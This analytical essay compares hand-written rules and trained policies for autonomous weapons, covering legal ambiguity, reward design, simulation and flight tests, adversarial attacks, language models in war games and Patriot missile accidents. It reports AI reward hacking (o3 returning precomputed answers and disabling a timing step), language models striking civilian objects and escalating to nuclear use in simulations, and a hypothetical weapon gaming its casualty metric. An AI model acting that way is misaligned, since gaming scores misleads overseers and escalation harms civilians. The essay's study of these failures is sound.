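Some comparisons do not depend on the value of k. If two attacks offer the same advantage, the one expected to harm fewer civilians is better at any exchange rate. In extreme cases, such as levelling a full apartment building to kill one rifleman, the attack is unjustified at any plausible k. Designers could therefore set a strict value and a lax one, permit attacks that pass the strict test, forbid those that fail the lax one, and refer the rest to a person. A weapon without a radio link would have to hold fire in the cases it could not refer. This rule would work for some missions,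 but the two values would still be a policy choice, because the text of the law does not supply them.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit has none of these complications, yet programmers who turned one into code got very different results. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that counted violations and issued mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, who had two weeks and a second dataset with the speed limits along the route.

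The researchers asked one group to implement "the letter of the law". For part of the class, they also wrote a detailed specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets for the same drive ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

The programmers had exact figures for the speed and the limit, so their ticket counts differed because of questions the law left open. Suppose a sensor reads a car's speed every second, and the driver is three miles an hour over the limit for a minute, except for two seconds in the middle. A program that issues a ticket for every reading over the limit issues 58, and one that issues a ticket for each unbroken stretch of speeding issues two. A program that ignores short dips in speed issues one, and a program with a tolerance of five miles an hour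 issues none. All four are defensible readings of a limit that legislators wrote for police officers, who take a few measurements and use their discretion. The data even included violations by a driver who was trying to comply, because hills pushed the car over the limit when its cruise control was set to exactly that speed.

After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that they said no, except for one who would agree if she could build in an exemption for herself.

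Weapons software raises the same kind of question. If a rule allows at most two expected civilian casualties per attack, the programmer has to decide what counts as one attack. A gun that fires six bursts, each with one expected casualty, complies if every burst is a separate attack, but reaches three times the limit if the bursts are a single attack. The experiment used students with no legal training and a civilian law, so the spread in its results is not an estimate for professional weapons software, but it does show that rules still need interpretation when the data are numerical.

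Including lawyers on the team may not prevent errors in translating law into code. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to build a program that tells users how part of the US Bankruptcy Code applies to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even the mixed teams mostly produced programs that gave incorrect advice and made the law stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice the errors. Escher and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how the two professions reason. A weapons programme would have more time and more reviewers than these small teams, which worked quickly. But a formal proof would not have caught the errors, because a program can match its specification exactly while both misstate the law.

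### Does a weapon only have to beat soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, who led the work on the ethical governor, has long argued that autonomous weapons should be judged against human soldiers rather than against perfection. Soldiers break the law of war, and a survey of American troops returning from Iraq found that some tolerated torture and the abuse of civilians. Robots would feel no fear or anger, could carry better sensors, and could be exposed to more risk before firing. Arkin reasons that using them would save civilians if they complied with the law more reliably than soldiers do. He proposed them only for narrow missions, such as clearing buildings, countering snipers and guarding a demilitarised zone.

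Schieman grants that this is about as good a moral reason for such weapons as anyone could want. He replies that soldiers who violate the law nearly always understand what it requires, which machines so far cannot do. But the comparison still holds, because a soldier's understanding of the law does not help the civilian he kills. That understanding matters if it helps soldiers make better decisions in cases that no rule anticipated.

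Hypothetical figures show how much the comparison depends on how common such cases are. Suppose soldiers make a wrongful attack in 1% of ordinary encounters and 10% of hard ones, while a weapon does so in 0.1% of ordinary encounters and 60% of hard ones. If 1% of encounters are hard, the weapon's overall rate is 0.7% and the soldiers' is 1.1%. If 5% are hard, the weapon's rate rises to 3.1% and the soldiers' only to 1.5%. The rates are equal when about 1.8% of encounters are hard. Arkin's comparison is therefore the right one, but it needs error rates from the setting where the weapon will operate, which a survey of soldiers' attitudes cannot provide.

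### Human Rights Watch and Schmitt on context

In 2012, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, written with a Harvard Law School clinic, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that distinction and proportionality require human judgement. For example, it said that a soldier must understand a person's intentions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and that a robot could not understand those intentions.

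In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013), Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, distinguished weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. A weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers may still have lawful uses where no civilians are present, such as an attack on tanks in a remote desert or on warships far from shipping routes. On proportionality, he suggested that people could set cautious limits on collateral damage in advance and adjust them for the operation.

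Schmitt is right that the same simple rule can be adequate in one place and unlawful in another. His answer works best against the cases that involve civilians, though, as the hard cases show:

| Setting | Hard cases that remain | Main danger for a simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles approaching a ship | None of the five | Mistaking an airliner for a missile |
| Tanks in an empty desert | Wounded and surrendering crews | Firing again at a crew that has given up |
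| A strip closed to civilians | Wounded and surrendering soldiers | Firing at a defector who is crossing over |
| A town | All five | Any of the errors above, and harm to bystanders |

The hard questions about people almost disappear only in the first setting, because the target has nobody in it. The case for simple rules is strongest there and much weaker for a weapon that attacks people, even in an empty desert. A force that buys a weapon for the desert may also later use it in a town.

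### Settling the terms before launch

Many defenders of autonomous weapons would leave the hard terms to the commander. Before activating the weapon, the commander and a legal adviser would decide that the area contains only enemy vehicles, that destroying them justifies a certain risk to civilians, and that the mission will last thirty minutes. The weapon would then need to apply only the simple tests. Commanders already make similar judgments when they approve an artillery strike, and under this arrangement someone who knows the operation would choose k.

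The approach depends on how long the commander's judgement remains true. Suppose civilians enter the area at random, on average once every ten hours. The probability that at least one group arrives during a mission of t hours is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is about 5% for half an hour and 91% for a full day. A short mission in a small area therefore removes much of the problem that a long patrol would leave to the weapon. But a soldier can surrender within seconds of the first shot, so a commander cannot settle that case in advance, even for a very short mission. Sari's objection to deciding on lawfulness at activation is strongest in this case.

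### Labels and rewards as specifications

A neural network might learn to recognise surrender from examples, without a definition, and use cues that no rule-writer would have listed. This advantage over a fixed list of gestures is the best reason to use trained perception to supply the inputs to written rules.

However, the examples used to train a learned policy need labels. When annotators disagree about whether a kneeling man is surrendering, the project manager has to issue guidelines or take a majority vote. That decision determines how the word "surrendering" applies in borderline cases, as a programmer's rule would, but it is less visible. Training also needs examples of the hard cases, and armed forces are unlikely to have thousands of recordings of people surrendering in unusual ways.

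Trial-and-error training replaces labels with rewards. Suppose a simulated weapon gains 10 points for destroying an enemy vehicle, loses 100 for destroying a civilian one and gets nothing for holding fire. If it believes a vehicle is hostile with probability p, it does best to fire when

10p − 100(1 − p) > 0,

which means when p exceeds about 91%. Raising the penalty to 1,000 moves the threshold to 99%. The designers have written both a confidence threshold and an exchange rate between military gain and civilian loss, although neither appears anywhere as a rule. If the simulator also awards 10 points for a vehicle whose crew has surrendered, it teaches the weapon to attack them.

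Schieman doubts that training would produce the right rule, though he has some sympathy with the view that a machine need only comply with the law, whether or not it represents the law explicitly. He argues that a network trained on examples of lawful conduct would not learn that attacks on civilians are always forbidden. At best it would learn a close approximation of this ban, and nobody could inspect the network to find where the two differ. A run-time check could add the absolute ban as a written rule, but it would still depend on a trained network to recognise civilians. Language models that can read written rules weaken Schieman's claim that trained systems lack any explicit representation of the law, but not his point about inspection.

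### Equal scores, different behaviour

Schieman's worry has a precise counterpart in machine learning. Suppose every military vehicle in the training data has both tracks and a gun turret, and every civilian vehicle has neither. A policy that fires at anything with tracks and a policy that fires at anything with a turret would both score 100% on this data. Only the first would fire at a bulldozer, which has tracks but no turret, and the data give no basis for choosing between the two policies.

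D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this happens in practice. They trained 50 image-recognition networks with the same design and the same pictures, varying only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy varied far more on degraded pictures, such as pixelated ones. Similarly, they found that networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease performed alike on photographs from familiar cameras but less consistently on those from a type of camera absent from the training data.

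An engineer who picks the network with the best test score may therefore be choosing at random among policies that would behave differently in smoke or at dusk. More data from those conditions would narrow the choice, as adding a predicate to the flowchart does, but in both cases someone must first notice which difference matters.

A policy can also score well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, documented several examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a faster program for a calculation on a graphics processor. The score was meant to measure whether the program was fast and correct, but o3's code found the answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a step that the software needed to time the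 program properly.

In 2023, newspapers reported that a simulated US Air Force drone had killed its operator because he kept vetoing strikes. The colonel who told the story then said it was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The story is better known than the METR case, but it is not evidence of the same thing, because only the METR case, which concerns software, actually happened. A weapon trained to minimise the civilian casualties that its own camera records could earn a perfect score in a similar way, by striking where smoke hides the people it hits.

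## What simulations and flight tests show about both kinds of policy

Most direct comparisons of rule-based and learned policies measure how well an aircraft flies, and hardly any measure whether it attacks the right people. Researchers choose problems with a clear score, such as catching a drone or winning a dogfight, and usually specify which object is the enemy. Their results are good evidence about steering and tactics, but they provide little evidence about the second box of the flowchart, where the policy has to establish whether the object is a military target.

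### Dogfights, from written rules to trained pilots

Rule-based programs flew the first automated dogfights. In the 1970s, NASA's Adaptive Maneuvering Logic fought human pilots in a simulator by predicting the result of several possible manoeuvres and scoring each one against written criteria. Later systems combined written rules with training. Ernest, Carroll and colleagues (2016) described one called ALPHA in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control in Simulated Air Combat Missions*. An evolutionary algorithm tuned its if-then rules, which used graded conditions such as "fairly close". Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, flew against ALPHA repeatedly in a simulator and never shot it down.

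Trained networks attracted wide attention in August 2020 with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition between eight teams run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programs flew simulated F-16s armed only with guns, first against opponents programmed by a Johns Hopkins University laboratory and then against each other. A policy from a small company, Heron Systems, won the competition and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. If the program and the pilot had been evenly matched, the program would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five fights, so the result was probably not luck. However, the test involved only one pilot on one day.

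The conditions also favoured the programs. Each received the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation at every moment, whereas a pilot has to keep the other aircraft in sight. Heron's policy relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which the contest allowed but Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

DARPA then moved to real flight with the X-62A, a modified F-16. According to the agency's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), trained policies first flew the aircraft in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The pilots on board and the aircraft's own safety limits could override the policy. DARPA reported that the pilots never had to switch the policy off during a dogfight, but it did not announce who won.

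The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. This shows that engineers could revise the system quickly, but the flights did not all test the same policy, and an early success and a late one may have come from quite different programs. The safety limits and the pilots were also part of the system, so the results apply to the supervised combination rather than to a network on its own.

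In 2025, Centaur, a trained system from the German company Helsing, flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter in mock combat beyond visual range. It manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The last of its three flights was against a real Gripen D. Saab's announcement, *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* (2025), did not compare Centaur with a rule-based alternative.

Simulated dogfights have grown from duels to team battles. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), each aircraft has three trained steering policies, for attacking, gaining a good position and escaping, and a trained "commander" chooses among them. Across 1,000 fights for each team size, teams with a commander won 90% of three-against-three battles and 83% of ten-against-ten, while a single network that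 had to learn steering and tactics together won none.

The opponents, however, chose among the same steering policies at random, in fixed proportions. The high win rates are therefore mainly evidence that choosing a tactic to suit the situation works better than choosing one at random. No team in the study followed written tactics. The simulated gun was also very lethal. An aircraft under fire within 3.5 kilometres had an 80% chance of being destroyed in each hundredth of a second, so its chance of surviving three hundredths of a second was 0.8%.

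### Chasing a drone with one camera

Armed forces use cheap interceptor drones against long-range attack drones such as the Shahed, and people mostly steer them by hand during the final approach. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko trained a neural network policy to do this steering. A trained detector draws a box around the target in the camera image, and a hand-written filter uses the box to estimate the target's position and speed. The policy turns this estimate into throttle and control-surface commands about 50 times a second. A person chooses the target, points the aircraft at it and switches the policy on.

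In simulation, the researchers compared the trained policy with two classical guidance laws that used the same perception. Pure pursuit steers straight at the target. Proportional navigation turns the interceptor in proportion to how fast its line of sight to the target rotates. It does this because the line does not rotate when two aircraft are on a steady collision course. Against targets that accelerated hard, the trained policy succeeded in 78% of runs, pure pursuit in 62% and proportional navigation in 54%.

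The order reversed for fast targets that flew straight. In training, no target had exceeded 12 metres a second along any axis. At 20 metres a second, pure pursuit caught 91.8% of targets and the trained policy only 70.2%. The angle of approach made an even larger difference. The policy had trained mainly on chases from behind, where it caught 83.3% of targets. At an angle of 45 degrees it caught 47.2%, slightly fewer than proportional navigation, but pure pursuit did much worse, at 29.2%. A written guidance law can therefore do worse than a network, even outside the network's training conditions.

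The policy then flew a real aircraft with a wingspan of 1.7 metres. It reached five of six stationary virtual targets and four of eight moving ones. In six attempts against a real aircraft whose pilot tried to dodge, van Hamersveld and colleagues count three interceptions. This count is generous, because their simulations required the interceptor to come within 3 metres, and video stills show the target about 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres away. The pilots broke off each attack to prevent a collision. The aircraft probably came closer than the stills show in the second and third cases, but the target's flight log was corrupted, so the exact distances are unknown. The flights did not test the classical laws, so they do not show which kind of policy works better outside a simulator.

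In one failed attempt, the detector locked on to a bird or another aircraft. The people on the ground also mistook it for the target and switched the policy on. The policy flew normally and was still following the filter's estimate 3.7 seconds after the last detection. The researchers had trained it to keep going through gaps in detection, which helped it catch a real target in another attempt, but they had never simulated a detection of the wrong object.

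The simulator had an error, discovered only after the flight tests, that made turning about twice as hard as it is in reality. The policy coped with the difference, probably helped by training that varied the aircraft's properties by up to 30%. This is encouraging evidence for the policy, but the error's late discovery is a warning about simulators.

### Hitting a target that weaves

Some trained policies keep most of their advantage in conditions absent from their training. In *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (2026), Gaudet simulated an interceptor that has to pass within 25 centimetres of a target flying at several times the speed of sound. Every version uses proportional navigation to generate steering commands, and only the autopilot that moves the fins differs. The standard autopilot uses formulas with settings from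 a lookup table. In the second version, a network adjusts these settings during flight, and in the third, a network controls the fins directly. The table below gives the percentage of hits in 5,000 simulations per case.

| Simulated conditions | Standard autopilot | Network adjusts settings | Network controls fins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion, no disturbances | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixed evasive manoeuvres | 70 | 80 | 95 |
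| The same, with twice the evasive acceleration | 52 | 53 | 83 |
| Target weaves with a period of one second | 24 | 30 | 88 |
| New range of starting conditions | 73 | 83 | 92 |
| New starting conditions and an unfamiliar abrupt weave | 42 | 47 | 70 |
| New starting conditions and a weave of changing frequency | 58 | 54 | 92 |

All rows except the first include small sensor distortions and errors in the aerodynamic model. The last two rows add manoeuvres that were absent from training. The abrupt weave lowered the direct network's hit rate by 22 percentage points, while the weave of changing frequency did not lower it. Gaudet trained the network on many different aerodynamic models and gave it a memory, which lets it adapt during a flight although its weights stay fixed. A version without memory hit only 6% of targets even in ideal conditions, so a learned policy's design can affect its performance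 more than the fact that it is learned.

The difference between 70% and 95% also affects how many interceptors a defender needs. If misses are independent, n interceptors with the standard autopilot all miss with probability 0.3ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 2.5, so the defender needs three to reach 95%. If the same weave defeats them all, adding interceptors helps less.

Gaudet's comparison is limited because it took place entirely in simulation, the interceptor received the target's exact relative velocity, and the same researcher developed both the networks and the standard autopilot. The network that adjusts settings would be easier to verify, since engineers could restrict it to a range in which the usual stability checks still apply, but that version hit 80% of evading targets, compared with 95% for the direct network.

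### When the training scenario is too easy

Firefighting simulations allow a cleaner comparison of coordination tactics because researchers can replay the same fire under different policies. In *Brittle by Design?*, Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) simulated five seaplanes and five electric aircraft that take off vertically. Every ten minutes, a coordinator with perfect information about the fire assigns each aircraft one of 17 tactics. The rule-based alternative always sends the seaplanes to protect towns and the electric aircraft to protect water sources.

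Each policy was tested on the same 1,000 fires per location. The score runs from −1 to 1. It falls as burnt area, cost, emissions and deaths rise, and a fire that escapes the area lowers it by one point.

| Policy | California | Pyrenees | Greek island, absent from all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on California | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
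| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

Even random tactics contained 87.9% of the California fires, so training there gave little reward for better choices. The policy trained only on California contained 98.1% of the fires there, but it did worse than the fixed rule in the Pyrenees and worse than random tactics on the island. Training in the Pyrenees, where even the best policies failed to contain most fires, transferred well to California and the island. A policy may therefore score highly in its training scenario only because that scenario is easy.

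Scores also depended on where a fire started and on the weather, even within one location. Çetinkaya and colleagues trained a policy on Pyrenean fires that always started at the same point, and it scored 0.927 on that fire. Its average dropped to −0.069 when fires could start anywhere in a surrounding area of four square kilometres. In California, the scores of the three main trained policies fell to between 0.326 and 0.380 in weather hotter, drier and windier than any in training. The trained policies were far less reliable in these conditions but still better than the fixed rule, which fell further, to 0.148.

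The fixed rule was not a strong baseline. It scored no better than random tactics in California, and the researchers acknowledge that it is not a validated model of expert practice. A rule that reassigned aircraft as the wind changed might have closed part of the gap.

### Looking for a weakness on purpose

An enemy, unlike a fire or the weather, can choose conditions that suit it. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2020) tested how trained policies perform against an opponent trained to beat them. In one of its simulated games, a humanoid robot tries to run past a blocker. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it by trial and error, for less than 3% of the time the runner had trained. The new blocker fell over and wriggled on the ground without touching the runner, yet it won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. Its odd posture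 alone made the runner stumble. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won almost every time.

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, has a similar weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker trained to play against KataGo that won more than 97% of their games, although human amateurs can beat it. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring, which KataGo does not defend until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

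Defences have helped only partly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried training on examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some of these defences stopped the original attacker, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. Gleave and colleagues similarly found that retraining their robots stopped one attacker but left the robots vulnerable to another.

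These attackers needed a great many practice games against a frozen copy of the policy. An armed force can make such practice harder by keeping its software secret, but an enemy who recovers one drone may obtain the policy that thousands of other drones use.

Secrecy matters just as much for written rules. Players of the 1980 arcade game *Pac-Man* memorised routes that escape the ghosts every time, because the ghosts respond to the same moves in the same way. A missile's guidance rule can be exploited in a similar way. Niu, Zhou and Xiong (2025), in *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile*, trained a simulated F-16 to escape missiles that follow proportional navigation or a close relative of it. The F-16 survived 80.89% of the attacks, and 85.06% when it detected the missile more than 8 kilometres away. It escaped by turning sharply when the missile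 was close, so that the line of sight rotated faster than the missile could follow.

This works because proportional navigation can command more acceleration than the missile can produce. The commanded acceleration is N × V × Ω, where N is a fixed gain, V the closing speed and Ω the rotation rate of the line of sight. With illustrative values of N = 4, V = 1,000 metres a second and Ω = 0.15 radians a second, the command is 600 metres per second squared, or about 61 g. The missiles in the study could manage at most 40 to 50 g. The aircraft's own policy combines a written rule with three trained networks, and the rule selects a network based on the missile's distance and direction. The result depends on the assumption that the aircraft can measure or estimate the missile's position and velocity.

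Both kinds of policy can thus be exploited, but the way to find the weakness differs. An enemy who reads the flowchart's fourth box knows that a mortar 280 metres from a hospital is safe from return fire, and the designers can read it too and consider changing it. The weakness of proportional navigation can be calculated. Gaudet cites a formula that relates a missile's largest miss to the frequency of the target's weave and the response time of the guidance system, so both sides can estimate which weave would make the missile miss by the most.

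A network has to be tested against weaving targets to find out how often it hits them. Gaudet's direct network hit every target that weaved with a period of 0.1 seconds, 63% at 0.5 seconds and 88% at one second. He found the dip at 0.5 seconds by testing that period, and the hit rate could be even lower somewhere between the periods he tested. Testing every combination of six conditions at five values each, with 144 simulated flights per combination, would take 2.25 million flights.

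Researchers can also observe a fault without being able to explain it. Van Hamersveld and colleagues noticed that their policy constantly swung the rudder from side to side, most strongly when the estimated distance to the target was large. They tested several explanations, including that the swinging improved the range estimates or acted as a brake, but confirmed none. If a hand-written autopilot did this, an engineer could trace the rudder command back through its formulas.

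The difference between written rules and learned policies is smaller when the rules depend on trained perception. The 300-metre limit is easy to read, but testers must search for the images that make a detector label a hospital as a warehouse, in the same way that they would search for a weakness in KataGo.

### Language models under written rules

A language model can take rules of engagement as ordinary text, so using one may avoid the need to translate them into code. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) asked eight models to help with obvious violations of humanitarian law. Most refused, but technical language and requests for code exposed weaknesses. Refusing an openly unlawful request is also much easier than recognizing that an ordinary-looking target is protected.

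Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated crises, where the models chose targets over several turns. All three selected civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on.

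Newer models escalate too. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them. These results are weak evidence of how a model would act at a checkpoint or when controlling a drone, but they show that a model may treat a grave step as an ordinary move when the setting rewards winning.

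Consistency matters as much as compliance, because a commander has to predict what the weapon will do. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) reports tests in which models, including GPT-4o, gave free-form advice in a simulated military crisis. Rewording a question without changing its meaning could alter the advice substantially, even with the models' sampling randomness turned off. By contrast, the five-box flowchart always gives the same action for the same five answers.

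Developers have since released stronger models, so the rates in these experiments describe only the versions tested. None of the four experiments tested whether a model obeys one fixed set of rules of engagement across thousands of changing sensor reports, as it would need to in a weapon. Such a test would have to vary the wording of both the rules and the reports, and count unnecessary refusals to fire as well as wrongful attacks.

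### What the simulators leave out

The simulated targets weave, accelerate and shoot back, but none is disguised as something else. A real enemy can paint a protective emblem on a lorry, launch a decoy with the outline of an attack drone, or fly close to an airliner. The firefighting coordinator receives perfect information, and every aircraft obeys its orders at once. Çetinkaya and colleagues note that delays, poor visibility and hostile interference often prevent both in practice.

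Damage is also harder to simulate than noise. Van Hamersveld and colleagues simulated wind, delayed images, jittery bounding boxes and detection gaps of up to 2.8 seconds. A gap is recognisable as missing data, but a camera that a hard landing has knocked two degrees out of line still gives a plausible direction. At 200 metres, that misalignment causes an error of 7 metres.

None of these flight and firefighting simulations includes moving civilians. The firefighting study counts deaths, but nobody in it runs, hides or goes back for a relative. Programmers could add people who do these things, but a policy trained in that simulator would learn only the behaviour the programmers had thought to include. This matters because a man sprinting towards a burning vehicle to rescue his brother may move much like an attacker.

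## How automated weapons have failed in service

Official inquiries into accidents cover much of what simulators leave out, such as dead transponders, missing radios and crews with a minute to decide. Most concern air defences with hand-written rules, because armed forces have used these for decades. Investigators can ask whether the software departed from its specification, whether the specification failed to express what people wanted, and whether the specification rested on a false assumption. Often more than one of these failures occurred.

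### The Patriot's clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery that should have engaged it never fired. The US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a rounding error that made the battery's timing less accurate with every hour it ran. The battery had been running for over 100 hours.

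After the radar first detected an object, the computer used the object's speed and the time of detection to predict where it would appear next if it were a Scud. The radar then processed only signals from the range gate, an area around that predicted point. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system treated it as a Scud.

The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds using 24-bit numbers. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. After n tenths of a second, the error was therefore

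n × 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ seconds.

A hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second, which gives an error of about 0.34 seconds. The GAO calculated how far this moved the gate:

| Hours of operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that the GAO gives elsewhere, the last shift would be 575 metres. The battery would have lost the Scud at either speed, because the system could no longer track one after about 20 hours.

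The prediction depends on the time between two detections, so the slow clock would have mattered less if both times had the same proportional error. A gap of one second would then have been wrong by only a millionth of a second. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate conversion to only some parts of the software. As a result, the computer was subtracting a slightly wrong time from a nearly correct one.

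Verification could have caught this fault, but only if the specification covered a long enough running time. The specification would say that for every running time up to T hours, the gate stays close enough to the target to track it. Bounding the rounding error takes a few lines of arithmetic, and the proof then succeeds for T = 8 but fails for T = 100. The Patriot's designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place, so a proof based on their assumption could have been correct without preventing the deaths at Dhahran.

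Two weeks before the failure at Dhahran, the Army learned from Israeli data that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50%, the point at which tracking fails, after 20 hours. Officials corrected the software but did not make this calculation, because they assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the failure.

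### A British Tornado that met the criteria

The Patriot's most serious failures in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were attacks on friendly aircraft. On 22 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado on its way back from Iraq and killed both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In simplified form, the rule was

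missile-like flight ∧ no friendly reply → anti-radiation missile.

The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The software therefore seems to have worked as programmed, and proving that it did would not have protected the aircraft. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might have missed an unexpected type of missile, but such broad criteria endanger friendly aircraft.

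The missing reply had more than one possible cause. The Tornado's transponder should have answered an encrypted challenge, but it had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes might not have saved the Tornado, because there is no firm evidence that its transponder answered any challenge during the mission. The Patriot's rule, like the ethical governor's landmark rule, counted missing information in favour of an attack.

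A person still had to approve the shot. The crew had about a minute to decide, and FlightGlobal reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had little information beyond the symbol on their screen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

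The crew complied with the rules of engagement. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the criteria and the rules of engagement themselves. The board's explanation is more convincing because a failed transponder alone does not explain why the computer classified a descending aircraft as a missile.

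### An order that changed one condition

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist, worked on the Army's later study of human factors in these accidents. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that after the loss of the Tornado, batteries left their computers in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before anything fired. The rule in automatic mode was, in effect,

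automatic mode ∧ hostile track ∧ launcher ready → fire.

According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare the launchers, but the order met the last condition for firing, and one fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found the F/A-18. If this account is right, the firing logic worked as written on a false input, and the safeguard depended on an officer remembering which mode the batteries were in.

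Central Command gave a different explanation. In its account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile and grew more confident as their reports agreed, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts disagree about where the track came from and what the order meant. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the Patriot accidents.

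The board found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for this war. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while only nine enemy ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriots defended. If the system wrongly classified a friendly aircraft as a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of all alarms would be false. The board also reported that the encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success; Patriots intercepted eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth.

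Hawley traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Engineers adapted Safeguard's engagement logic for the Patriot, which works in lower, more crowded airspace where objects are harder to identify. Hawley calls the resulting rules brittle. Hand-written rules can therefore perform worse when conditions change, much as trained networks do.

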